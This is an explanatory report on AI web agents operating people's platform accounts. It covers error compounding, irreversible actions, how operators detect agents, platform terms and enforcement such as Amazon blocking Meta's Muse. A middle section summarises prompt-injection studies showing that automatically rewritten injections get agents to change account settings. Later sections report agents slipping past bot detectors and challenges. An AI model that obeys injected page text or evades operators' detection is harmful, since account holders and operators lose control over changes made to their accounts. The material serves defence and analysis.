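If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 30-step task 74% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To finish 95% of its 30-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.83% of the steps right.

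Errors aren't independent. An agent that misunderstands a date field may repeat the mistake in every listing, and an agent that has selected the right show may not have to select it again. The formula roughly explains why long tasks are hard, but a trial on the console gives a better estimate of the agent's reliability.

Agents can also recover from errors. Suppose the agent notices a fraction c of its failed steps, undoes any damage and tries each one once more with the same chance of success. The probability that a step succeeds is now:

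p + (1 − p) × c × p

If p is 0.99 and the agent notices 90% of its errors, each step succeeds about 99.9% of the time and a 30-step task about 97% of the time. If it notices only half of them, the task succeeds about 86% of the time. Good checking can therefore improve a long task's success rate as much as using a considerably more accurate model. Anthropic found something similar when it tested its Claude 4.6 models on operating software. Once the models could retry, they succeeded as often with a medium amount of reasoning as with a high amount.

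The calculation assumes that the agent can undo a failed step, which isn't true of publishing or paying. Suppose the agent presses "publish" and the page freezes. The request may never have reached the platform, or the platform may have published the episode but the confirmation was lost. Both look the same from the browser. If the agent presses the button again, it may publish the episode twice or, with a payment, charge the user twice. If confirmations go missing after 2% of successful submissions, an agent that always retries will create about four duplicates in a batch of 200.

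Many payment APIs prevent duplicate payments by letting a program attach a unique key to each request. If the same key arrives again, the server returns the earlier result without taking a second payment. A web page may have a similar safeguard, but the agent usually can't tell, so it should check the account's records for the episode or the payment before trying again. The records may not yet show a request that the platform is still processing, so if it's unclear whether a payment went through, the safest course is to stop and ask the account holder.

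### Prompt injection

A person reading a listener's comment in a console knows that a stranger wrote it, but a model receives both the comment and its user's instruction as text and may confuse them. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in a page or message that an agent mistakes for its user's instruction. Consoles contain plenty of text from outsiders, including customer messages and product reviews, so a page can be dangerous even when its operator is trustworthy.

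Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, studied the problem using injections from real websites. Perplexity, whose researchers worked with Purdue and Rutgers, collected more than 32,000 of them from pages that a browser agent had read over about a year. Some posed as policy updates or verification requests. The researchers rebuilt the surrounding pages to protect privacy and gave seven AI models ordinary tasks on them.

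The injections, copied exactly as found, succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then had software rewrite each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in total. Success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five models. These rates measure what a persistent attacker could achieve, and an ordinary user would meet such an attack much less often. An attacker who leaves a comment on a podcast can't normally watch the owner's agent respond and try again, but they could practise on their own copy of the same agent.

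The attacks that matter most to an account holder are those that change something, such as a setting or a file, because an attack that only corrupts the agent's answer leaves the account unchanged. Rewritten attacks of this kind succeeded on 8% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 5, 29% with GPT-5.5, and 59% to 91% with the other models.

Agents did better in Saban (2026), *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, where none of 140 attacks using hand-written injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in multi-step browser tasks. With that many attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Saban attributes the high rates in other studies largely to software-optimised attack text, which fits the jump Chen and colleagues found when they began rewriting. The same models were far more vulnerable as coding agents, so resistance in a browser may not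 carry over to an agent that also runs programs on the user's computer.

Newer models may resist these attacks better. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but Chen and colleagues didn't try their rewritten attacks on it or on GPT-6 Astra.

A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. In about three quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also recognised the injection as an attack when researchers asked it to classify the page. This supports using a separate detector to check pages before the agent acts on them. Anthropic's browser and computer tools include one by default. If it flags a possible injection, it prompts the model to check whether the instruction came from the user.

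False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. GPT-6 Astra classified the pages best among the general models, but it wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless ones. An agent that stopped at every seventh page would be almost useless for routine work. A small detector the researchers trained for this task wrongly flagged only 1% to 7% of harmless pages.

### Credentials and irreversible acts

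Passwords need protection even if nobody attacks the agent, because the model's provider receives any password included in the instruction or visible in a screenshot. OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots, and Anthropic advises against giving the model login details. The account holder can log in before the agent takes over, which protects the password but still lets the agent do anything the session allows.

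Limiting what the session can do is therefore a stronger protection. Anthropic recommends a dedicated account with few privileges for any task that needs a login. If a console offers team roles, the podcaster could give the agent one that lets it prepare drafts but not publish or see payment details. Many consoles have no such role, so the agent gets the owner's full permissions.

Developers can also use a harness to limit the agent to approved websites and to block any action the task doesn't need. The website limit helps against injections meant to send data elsewhere, but does little against a customer message containing instructions to change a price in the same console. Limits on actions are more useful there, because an agent that can only read reports can't change prices whatever the message contains.

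Some tasks require the agent to take actions that are hard to reverse, and a mistake can then do as much damage as an attack. OpenAI tells developers to keep users in control of purchases, destructive changes and sending data. It counts typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, since a page can collect text before anyone presses "submit".

Confirmation works only if the person sees exactly what they are approving. For the scheduled episode, they need to see the name of the show, the episode title and the time just before the final click. People who are asked often can start approving out of habit, and Claude in Chrome lets users allow all actions on a site for the rest of a session. That permission is convenient for reading reports but risky in a console where it also covers deleting a show.

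A model can request several actions at once, so Anthropic tells developers who use confirmations to check before each action in the batch. Otherwise the agent could fill in a form and submit it before the user can object. The page can also change between the approval and the click. One of OpenAI's sample programs checks the button's position again immediately before clicking, and doesn't click if the button has moved.

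## How do operators detect and limit automated clients?

An operator sees the requests that reach its servers and, if it adds monitoring code to its pages, the clicks, keystrokes and scrolling in the browser. It can't see the AI model or the harness behind a session, so it has to work out from this activity whether software is acting, whose it is and whether to intervene. Most operators combine several kinds of evidence because no single kind is enough to settle all three questions.

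### What each layer can tell the operator

A robots.txt file lists an operator's rules for crawlers but gives the operator no information about visitors. For *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) requested the file from 555 commercial sites, and 63 refused, so a crawler designed to follow those sites' rules couldn't have read them.

An openly identified crawler includes its name in the user-agent string, which lets the platform operator look up who runs it. An agent using Chrome usually sends Chrome's ordinary string, which correctly identifies the browser but doesn't mention the agent.

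The network address shows roughly where a request comes from. A data-centre address suggests a crawler or a hosted agent, though some people reach the web through company networks or privacy services that use data centres. Operators also keep or buy records of addresses that have sent spam or attacks. A clean record shows only that nobody has reported trouble from that address, and one record may cover a whole office that shares an address.

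A browser fingerprint is a combination of technical details, such as screen size, fonts, time zone and the number of processor cores, that code in a page can read from the browser. Operators can use it to detect that many supposedly separate visitors have identical machines, or that a browser's details contradict each other. A fingerprint describes the browser, so it can't show whether a person or a program is using that browser.

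Operators can record a visitor's behaviour over time to help detect automation, including how the pointer moves, how text enters a field and in what order the visitor opens pages. This takes longer than reading a fingerprint, and it means monitoring every customer to find the automated sessions.

Operators can also show the visitor a CAPTCHA, a task that was meant to be easy for people and hard for software, such as picking out the pictures that contain a bus. Passing shows that the visitor could solve the task at that moment, but now that AI models can read images, it is much weaker evidence that the visitor is human.

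With repeated authentication, the operator asks the user for a password or code again during a session. This protects well against someone who has stolen a login cookie, and it can ensure the owner knows about a sensitive change. But the operator still can't tell who will make the next click, because an account holder may enter the code and then let an agent continue.

A rate limit restricts how many requests an account or IP address can make in a given time. The operator doesn't need to know whether a person or a program is making them. Rate limits protect servers well, but they may not affect a web agent, which may work more slowly than a person.

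### Local agents and agents that announce themselves

Unlike a customer, a crawler typically loads many pages from a data centre without logging in, and it may not run the code in those pages.

A local agent in the account holder's own browser differs far less from a human user. It uses the account holder's login cookie, network address and fingerprint, and the account holder may have answered the last challenge in person. Of the layers above, only behaviour is likely to show a difference, but one session can contain both human and automated behaviour. For example, a podcaster might log in, have an agent fill in the episode form and then press "publish" personally.

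An agent that identifies itself is the easiest to block, because the operator needs only one rule that matches its name. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents on three tasks each, using a site protected by the free tools of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, with the controls for blocking AI bots switched on. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, a hosted agent listed in its directory of verified bots. The paper concludes that Manus probably made the block possible by identifying itself.

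The rules for two local agents, Claude's browser extension and Perplexity's browser Comet, blocked only requests from the two companies' servers. The browsers on the researchers' machines finished their tasks, so an operator checking its log of blocked requests could believe it had stopped an agent that was still working.

This gives agent providers a reason not to announce their agents. Amazon put up a barrier against Comet in 2025, and the lawsuit that followed centred on Perplexity's decision not to reveal an active agent in the user-agent string. A user-agent string is also easy to copy, so an operator that wants to admit one provider's agent needs better proof, such as a cryptographic signature. Signatures don't help the operator recognise agents that don't use them.

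### Can behaviour identify an agent?

Wang and colleagues also tested how well an operator could recognise agents that don't identify themselves. They built a website that recorded browser details and behaviour, then had each of the seven agents complete 1,000 trials divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 human sessions. The researchers trained a program to classify each session as human or as one of the seven agents.

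The agents behaved very differently from the students. None moved the pointer across the page; it jumped straight to each place they clicked. Several pasted or inserted text instead of typing it, and those that typed did so much faster and more regularly than people. The students also scrolled for longer than most of the agents.

The table gives the program's F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. For the last column, the researchers trained the program on two of the tasks and tested it on the third.

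| Evidence | Same kinds of task in training and testing | A task absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The last column matters more to an operator, whose customers do many things that a training set won't contain. Detection was much less accurate there when it used behaviour alone. Adding fingerprints restored most of the accuracy, but the experiment probably overstates how much they would help with local agents. The researchers ran those agents on a few test machines, while the students used their own computers, so the program could partly tell agents from people by recognising the test machines. In ordinary use, a local agent runs on the account holder's computer and shares its fingerprint. Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that people and agents never share a fingerprint.

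An operator may also have to decide whether to stop an automated purchase or publication before it has enough evidence. The program needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best accuracy, or about one minute when it could also use fingerprints. Most of the agents finished a task within three minutes.

Detectors designed for older bots can also mistake AI agents for humans. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested three programs that sort visitors into humans and bots. One classed 39.1% of AI agents as human, and another classed 34.5% as human. The third caught every agent, but it relied on cues such as the absence of scrolling and pointer movement. The researchers consider these cues brittle because they are side effects of how current agents work. The third detector used the same machine-learning method as Wang and colleagues, whose results also depended heavily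 on pointer movement.

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026) tested six agents on sites protected by commercial and open-source defences, and some got past every one. Combining network, request and browser data still distinguished all six from humans and from one another. Features meant to hide automation often made agents easier to detect. The sites were therefore receiving enough information to recognise the agents, but the defences didn't fully use it.

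According to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, *Broken Gates*, a 2026 study of web defences by Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, found that challenges don't reliably stop agents.

All these results will age quickly. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's fingerprint change while they were still collecting data, and they expect agents to behave more like people in future. Their test didn't cover Cloudflare's paid service, and Cloudflare has changed its products since then. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a newer system that analyses behaviour continuously, including cursor movement.

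### How often do sites turn agents away?

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent openly automated visitors to real shops and recorded what happened. They work for Evolutionairy AI, which has a commercial interest in assessing merchants.

On 30 September 2026, they requested the home pages of the 555 sites with two clients: a simple program that fetched pages, and a headless browser, which loads pages normally but has no visible window. Both gave the same project name and a link to the company, and neither tried to pass a challenge.

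Each client could read about three quarters of the sites. Neither could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). Some of those failures were timeouts or other technical problems, but 76 sites (13.7%) returned a challenge, a block or an error to both clients. The share that neither client could read ranged from 8% for sports and venue sites to 43% for the 35 travel sites, and was 29% for retail sites.

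Three of the four large merchants examined in depth refused the declared clients access to the pages with offers. An AI assistant could then read those pages at all three merchants when it used a person's ordinary browser, with the person present and approving each step.

The study can't establish that sites treated the declared clients worse because they declared themselves automated. It didn't test an otherwise identical client that made no such declaration, and the personal browser differed from the declared clients in other ways too. At 25 sites the simple program could read the home page while the headless browser met a challenge or refusal, and at 10 sites it was the other way round. Both clients gave the same name, so those sites were probably reacting to something other than the declaration as well.

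The census also covered only public home pages, on one day and from one location in Canada. A logged-in console may be stricter or more lenient than its operator's home page. Still, a substantial minority of retail sites will probably refuse a business's openly declared agent.

### Cloudflare's changing defaults

Much of this depends on a few security companies, and one company's settings can affect many sites. In the census, one unnamed bot-management service accounted for 61 of the 119 sites that challenged or refused at least one client.

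Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, has changed its defaults several times. In July 2025, it began blocking AI training crawlers on all new domains unless the owner chose otherwise, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). A crawler collecting training data does something very different from an agent that updates its user's own account, but people sometimes describe the change as a general block on AI agents. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites it as evidence that infrastructure companies block agents by default.

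A year later, Cloudflare drew that distinction itself. *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) divides AI traffic into Search, Agent and Training, and every Cloudflare customer can set a rule for each. The Agent category covers software acting in real time on a person's behalf, including Claude or Gemini operating Chrome. A site can block a category everywhere, block it only on pages with advertisements, or leave it unblocked.

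From 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default for new domains was to block Agent and Training traffic on pages with advertisements. *Your site, your rules*, the announcement by Lee and Becker, explains that an advertisement signals that the owner meant a person to see the page. The default should not affect most consoles, because a page for uploading an episode or changing a price doesn't usually carry advertising. An owner can still choose to block agents on every page, and Cloudflare's defaults don't affect a platform that runs its own defences.

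Until July 2026, Cloudflare allowed verified bots by default. Now it admits a verified agent only if the site allows that agent's category, and it still blocks unverified bots by default. To get a bot verified, its operator must represent itself honestly and not abuse its access. These rules apply only to agents that Cloudflare recognises, and Wang and colleagues' test suggests that it can miss agents running in people's own browsers.

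Cloudflare had planned to apply the Training rule to crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, including Google's. On the day the new defaults took effect, however, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse AI training while staying in search results.

In November 2026, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced controls that let site owners set individual rules for the leading personal agents. Many users may share a hosted agent, so blocking it for one user's abuse would shut out the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes an identifier that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the others. This should matter most on public pages, because in a console the operator already knows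 which account is responsible.

### What traffic figures measure

Automated visits are increasing, but the best-known figures are weak evidence about consoles. Crawling triggered by a user's action grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 in Cloudflare's network data, according to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues. This category includes a chatbot fetching a page to answer a question, so most of the growth may not come from agents acting in accounts.

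Weiss and colleagues report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and present this as a milestone for agents. The figure covers only requests for web pages, not streaming, gaming or app use, according to VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data*. It also includes search crawlers, scrapers and malicious bots. Among the crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, training accounted for 52% of requests in June 2026 and mixed purposes for more than 36%, leaving less than 12% for everything else.

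The figures may also undercount automated requests. If a detection system mistakes a local agent for the person whose browser it uses, it counts the agent's requests as human. No figure here measures the share of an operator's own logged-in sessions that involve an agent, yet that share largely determines how far the operator can trust a detector.

### Why a good detector can often be wrong

Suppose a platform has 10,000 sessions, of which 2% are automated. Its detector catches 95% of the automated sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. It therefore flags 190 of the 200 automated sessions and 98 of the 9,800 human sessions. Of the 288 flags, 98 (34%) are wrong.

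The general formula is:

share of flags that are wrong = (human share × false-alarm rate) ÷ (human share × false-alarm rate + automated share × detection rate)

The result depends heavily on how common automation is. The table keeps the detection rate at 95%.

| Automated sessions | Wrong flags if 1% of humans trigger one | Wrong flags if 0.1% of humans trigger one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 84% | 34% |
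| 2% | 34% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.4% |

A detector that works well on a public page full of crawlers may therefore perform badly in a console where nearly every visitor is a person. Research samples with few human sessions can hide this problem. In Wang and colleagues' data, only 546 of about 7,500 sessions were human, and the program's final test used roughly 109 of them. The program made no errors when it used both kinds of evidence, but with so few human sessions, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, if 2% of a platform's sessions were automated, more than half of the program's flags would be wrong even if it caught every agent.

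Correctly flagging a session as automated also doesn't prove abuse. Some of the 190 automated sessions in the example may belong to authors collecting their own sales figures, so the operator still has to decide whether what the software did was harmful.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the operator does next. Asking all 288 flagged users to confirm a change would take perhaps half a minute from each of the 98 people wrongly flagged, whereas suspending their accounts would cut them off from their business until someone reviewed the decision. An uncertain flag can justify a confirmation or a temporary limit much more easily than a suspension.

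### Who gets the false alarms?

False alarms spread evenly across customers would be a minor but common nuisance. At a 1% false-alarm rate, someone who logs in 250 times a year would have a 92% chance of at least one that year.

The same people are likely to trigger false alarms repeatedly, because whatever makes them look automated stays the same from one session to the next. In the extreme case, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate could flag the same 1% of customers at every login and never flag anyone else, with the same average accuracy as a detector whose false alarms are spread evenly across customers.

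Disabled people are particularly at risk of being mistaken for agents. Someone who navigates with a keyboard or a screen reader may never move a pointer. A blind customer could therefore show the same lack of pointer movement and scrolling that helped one detector catch every agent. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, much as the agents in Wang and colleagues' study did. The studies don't measure how often such mistakes happen, and a sample of 56 undergraduates is unlikely to include many people who use these tools. An operator should test its detector with people who do before letting it block anyone.

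Challenges add a barrier even for people the detector has classified correctly. Someone who can't see a picture puzzle needs an alternative, and an audio version doesn't help a person who is also deaf. A code sent to a phone can be difficult for someone who can't reach the phone or type quickly. If a disabled customer uses an agent because the console is hard to use, blocking the agent can shut out the customer.

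Other customers can look suspicious for ordinary reasons. An agency may manage fifty clients' accounts from one office network, a traveller may log in from an unfamiliar country, and a privacy-conscious user may have a browser that reveals little about itself. Password managers fill in fields without any typing. Lee and Becker acknowledge part of this problem when they write that a system built on trusted identities may not reach users who can't risk being identified.

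### Quotas

A quota limits how much each account can do, so the operator does not have to determine who or what is acting. Bandara and colleagues favour rate limits over blanket blocking for a similar reason, as part of their argument that agents should have the same access as the people they represent. They propose a redesign of the web and do not measure how well such limits would work.

Kindle Direct Publishing's limit on new titles, now two per format per week, is a quota of this kind. Amazon can enforce it without judging how anyone uses the form, so people who navigate with a keyboard instead of a mouse are no more likely to be suspected of automation.

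The limit slows some legitimate publishers, such as a small press reissuing its out-of-print novels. It also applies regardless of how carefully a book was made, so Amazon still has to review submissions.

arXiv, a server where researchers share papers that journals may not yet have reviewed, adopted a similar measure on 1 October 2026. Each person can now submit two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), presents the cap as a stopgap in response to AI.

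Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The monthly total grew by 4.4%, but October is a day longer, so the daily average rose by only about 1%.

The cap didn't reduce total submissions in its first month, which is unsurprising because it restricts only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers. It doesn't limit how many people submit, and about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to produce October's total.

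But one month's total doesn't show that the cap failed. Submissions might have risen faster without it, and the total doesn't show whether the most prolific submitters sent fewer papers or whether quality improved. To find out, arXiv would have to compare how many papers individuals submitted, and how many its moderators rejected, before and after the change.

Quotas also work only where harm grows with volume. Two books a week may be a reasonable limit for a publishing service, but a single fraudulent change of bank details can empty an account. Asking the owner to confirm such a change gives better protection than a quota.

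## What do platform terms forbid, and what can happen to the account holder?

Terms of service let an operator forbid automation that it can't reliably detect, and let it act against an account without going to court. Few platforms forbid all automation. Some require permission, some require an agent to identify itself, and others forbid specific methods or acts, such as running scripts on the website or sending bulk messages.

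### What six platforms forbid

| Platform | Version | Type of rule | What the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | User agreement effective February 2026 | Ban without permission | Automated access for any purpose |
| YouTube | Terms of December 2023 | Ban without permission | Automated access, except by search engines that follow robots.txt |
| LinkedIn | User agreement of November 2025 | Ban without permission | Bots, scraping and automated contact management, among others |
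| X | Terms of January 2026, with separate automation rules | Outright ban on a method | Scripts that operate the website; software may post through the API |
| WhatsApp | Terms of January 2021 | Ban on particular acts | Bulk and automatic messages |
| Amazon's store | Conditions of August 2026 | Duty to identify the agent | All agents, which must also stop if Amazon asks |

eBay's agreement drew attention for naming AI agents, but it had already banned them. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compares the two versions. The old one forbade robots and "other automated means" for any purpose without eBay's express permission. The new one adds examples, including "buy-for-me agents" and any process that tries to place orders without human review. A shopper might conclude that an agent is acceptable if a person reviews the order. However, the examples don't narrow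 the general ban, so that agent still needs permission.

eBay had put a similar rule in its robots.txt file by December 2025, as Modern Retail (2025) reported. The file for its shopping cart also blocks every automated agent except Google's shopping bot, according to CX Network, which quotes eBay's explanation that such rules keep interactions "predictable and safe". Robots.txt is only advisory, so eBay needs the user agreement to turn the request into an obligation.

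YouTube's rule applies to the open-source publishing tool described earlier, which uploads videos through a logged-in account. The user owns the account and the video but still needs YouTube's written permission to automate the page. Uploading through the official API avoids this requirement.

LinkedIn forbids bots, scraping and the use of other interfaces, according to ConductAtlas' *LinkedIn Dos and Don'ts*. The current agreement is dated 3 November 2025, and ConductAtlas' *LinkedIn User Agreement* records no change up to 21 October 2026. Its predecessor, LinkedIn's *User Agreement* (2024), also forbade members to share their accounts. Using a hosted agent might count as sharing, because the provider holds the member's login session. Using a local agent is harder to describe as sharing, although the ban on bots may still cover it.

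### Amazon's duty to identify

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) set unusually detailed rules for agents, which they define as software or services that take "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. An agent must include the word "Agent" and its own name in the user-agent string of every request. It may not imitate human typing or complete CAPTCHAs, and it must answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. It must also stay away if Amazon has asked it to.

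Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, which makes them easy to block, so an agent may use the store only as long as Amazon allows it. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* (2026) found the same requirements in the 14 August 2026 version of the terms.

This rule is awkward for a local agent that shares a browser with the customer. To follow it exactly, the agent would have to change the user-agent string for its own requests and restore it when the customer took over.

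Amazon added an Agent Policy to its separate contract with sellers on 4 March 2026. According to Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* (2026), AI agents must identify themselves, follow the policy and stop their access when asked. The announcement also mentions "automated software", which worried sellers who have long used ordinary programs. One asked about software that collects orders and returns tracking numbers, and another about a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon. Amazon hadn't answered the second question when PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* (2026) was published. Amazon's announcement doesn't specify how much automation makes a program an agent.

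### How the terms become binding

The clearest way to accept terms is to check a box or click a button that expressly signals agreement, which lawyers call clickwrap. The least clear is browsewrap, where a site only links to its terms and treats use of the site as acceptance. US courts are much less willing to enforce browsewrap unless the visitor knew about the terms or could hardly have missed them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, required reasonably conspicuous notice and an action that clearly showed agreement.

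Most platforms ask people to accept their terms at sign-up, so a person with a seller or publishing account will usually find it hard to deny having agreed to them. It is less clear whether visitors without an account have agreed. In its 2024 agreement, LinkedIn claimed to bind anyone who accessed its services, including unregistered visitors.

When an operator changes its terms, the question of whether account holders have agreed to them arises again. eBay emailed users about its 2026 update, and Amazon emailed shoppers about its August revision. According to PPC Land, Amazon treats continued use as acceptance, without requiring a click. Continued use can bind customers who received adequate notice, but the operator may have to prove that they did. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply newer terms to a delivery driver because Amazon hadn't shown that its email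 gave him proper notice. An account holder disputing a new rule on agents would therefore want to know what the operator sent and when.

Amazon's conditions also apply to members of the customer's household and others who use the account, and they make the customer responsible for everything done under it. So a customer can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent made the purchase.

### What must an operator prove?

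To win a contract claim, an operator has to show that the account holder broke a term that bound them. To get compensation, it generally also has to show that the breach caused a loss. One customer's agent may cost a shop a few cents in server time and in advertisements that no person sees, far less than a lawsuit would cost. A court can sometimes order someone to stop when money would be an inadequate remedy, but the chance of such an order rarely justifies suing an individual customer.

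X avoids part of the problem by setting damages in advance. Under its terms, someone who accesses more than a million posts in a day in breach of the terms owes $15,000 per million, or 1.5 cents per post. The clause targets mass scraping and wouldn't normally affect someone who automates their own posts. A court could also refuse to enforce the sum if it considered it a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of X's loss.

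Suing the agent provider makes more financial sense, since one case could stop thousands of agents. But the provider may never have accepted the terms. Amazon's terms cover anyone who chooses to "enable" an agent's use of its services, although a company can't bind a stranger just by mentioning them in a contract. But continuing to use a service after learning its terms can count as acceptance. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a US appeals court held Verio to terms it received each time it queried a database, because it kept submitting queries after it knew the terms.

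An operator can also accuse the provider of inducing customers to break their contracts with the operator. Generally, the operator must show that a contract existed, the provider knew about it, the provider intentionally caused a breach, and the breach caused a loss. Some states require more. In Washington, whose law governs Amazon's conditions, the operator must also show that the provider had an improper purpose or used improper means.

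*MDY v. Blizzard* is a useful precedent because the software acted in its users' own accounts. MDY sold Glider, a program that played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft for its users, although the game's terms banned bots. Blizzard reported 465,000 complaints about bots in a little over three years and said it spent $940,000 a year responding to them. The trial judge found that MDY had wrongly interfered with players' contracts. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit set that finding aside because the facts needed a trial, but it held MDY liable on a separate claim over getting past Blizzard's bot detection. Platforms can still bring the interference claim, but they may have to prove it at trial, even against a provider whose whole product depended on customers breaking the rules.

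### Amazon's block of Muse

In September 2026, Amazon used its terms against Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta that could shop for its users. After Meta declined Amazon's request to remove its store from Muse, Amazon began blocking the assistant on the evening of Sunday 20 September. Bishop (2026) reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

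People who sent the AI agent Muse to Amazon's store saw a popup saying that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon's main dispute was with Meta, but the popup reminded customers of their own contract with Amazon.

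Amazon's first objection was that Meta had never told it that Muse would visit the store, and that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing. If Muse didn't identify itself, it was breaking the rule on user-agent strings. Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits anyway, since it showed the popup to Muse's users.

Amazon also said that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had written in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". According to Meta, the information users share goes into secure storage, and the agent can use it without seeing it. Both companies may be right. Keeping passwords from the AI model stops the model from repeating or leaking them, but Meta's systems still hold them, so Amazon's concern about storage remains.

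According to Constantin, Business Insider reported two other complaints, that Muse scraped account data and that agents bypass the personalisation on Amazon's pages. The second is partly commercial, because Amazon earned $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026 and has less advertising to sell if an agent does the browsing. A customer who wants the cheapest batteries may be happy to lose the recommendations.

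An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, saying that such an app should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits the negotiation between the two companies better than the customer's position. A delivery app brings a restaurant orders from the app's own customers, whereas Muse acted in accounts that people already had with Amazon.

Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent but left customers free to shop for themselves, although its terms would let it go further. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. On 21 September, Amazon also relied on contract law in a revised complaint against Perplexity.

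### From a warning to a closed account

Most operators reserve much broader powers over accounts than they would have in court. Amazon's conditions let it refuse service or close an account "in its sole discretion". LinkedIn can restrict or suspend a member for breach or misuse, and its 2024 agreement let either side end the contract at any time with notice. An operator with such a clause may not have to prove that an agent broke a rule before closing the account.

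The mildest sanction is a warning, such as the Muse popup. An operator may also end the login session and ask for a password or code, which stops a hosted agent until the owner logs in again. Next, it may limit some functions. LinkedIn's agreement allows it to limit how many connections a member has and whether they can contact others, so a salesperson could keep a profile but lose what they pay for. Suspension or closure cuts off everything in the account, including work unrelated to the agent.

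A creator can lose money as well as access. Under Kindle Direct Publishing's terms, authors forfeit unpaid royalties if Amazon ends the agreement because they broke its content rules or gave false assurances about their rights. Automated uploading is not itself one of these grounds, but an agent could give Amazon one by uploading somebody else's text, and it could repeat the mistake across a whole catalogue before the author noticed.

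X has been the bluntest about automation. In its automation rules, it already threatened to permanently suspend people who use scripts to operate the website. In February 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that if a human wasn't tapping on the screen, X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner was only experimenting. Read literally, the warning would also cover software that posts through the API, which X sells for that purpose, so it was probably aimed at spam and automation of the website. The threat to associated accounts is especially serious for an agency, because a test on one client's account could put the others at risk.

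It is hard to know how often operators carry out such threats against ordinary account holders, because platforms rarely publish their reasons for individual suspensions and automation is only one possible cause. Datablist's *LinkedIn Account Restriction Explained*, a software vendor's guide, lists content, profile information and identity as other categories in LinkedIn's notices. It recommends responding to the category given in the notice instead of assuming that LinkedIn has detected a browser extension. This is sensible advice, since apologizing for automation won't help someone whose account was restricted over an unverified name.

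In December 2025, LinkedIn removed Artisan, a start-up that sells agents for finding and contacting potential customers. Artisan's chief executive told TechCrunch that LinkedIn had objected to the company's use of LinkedIn's name and to data suppliers that scraped the site. Artisan got back in about two weeks later by discussing these objections with LinkedIn and making changes. An individual member may not get such a detailed explanation or have anyone to discuss it with.

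### How can an account holder appeal?

Amazon lets sellers in its Account Health Assurance programme dispute up to three enforcement decisions in six months through a formal process called Seller Challenge, and it promises a response within 48 hours, according to PPC Land. The three-dispute limit could be a problem if one faulty tool triggered several decisions at once.

A shopper's route is slower because Amazon's August 2026 conditions require a customer to contact customer service, then submit a notice of dispute and negotiate for 60 days before starting arbitration. Small claims court remains an option for disputes that qualify. As PPC Land points out, an arbitrator's decision has no effect on other customers' cases, so a customer who won a dispute over an agent would set no precedent.

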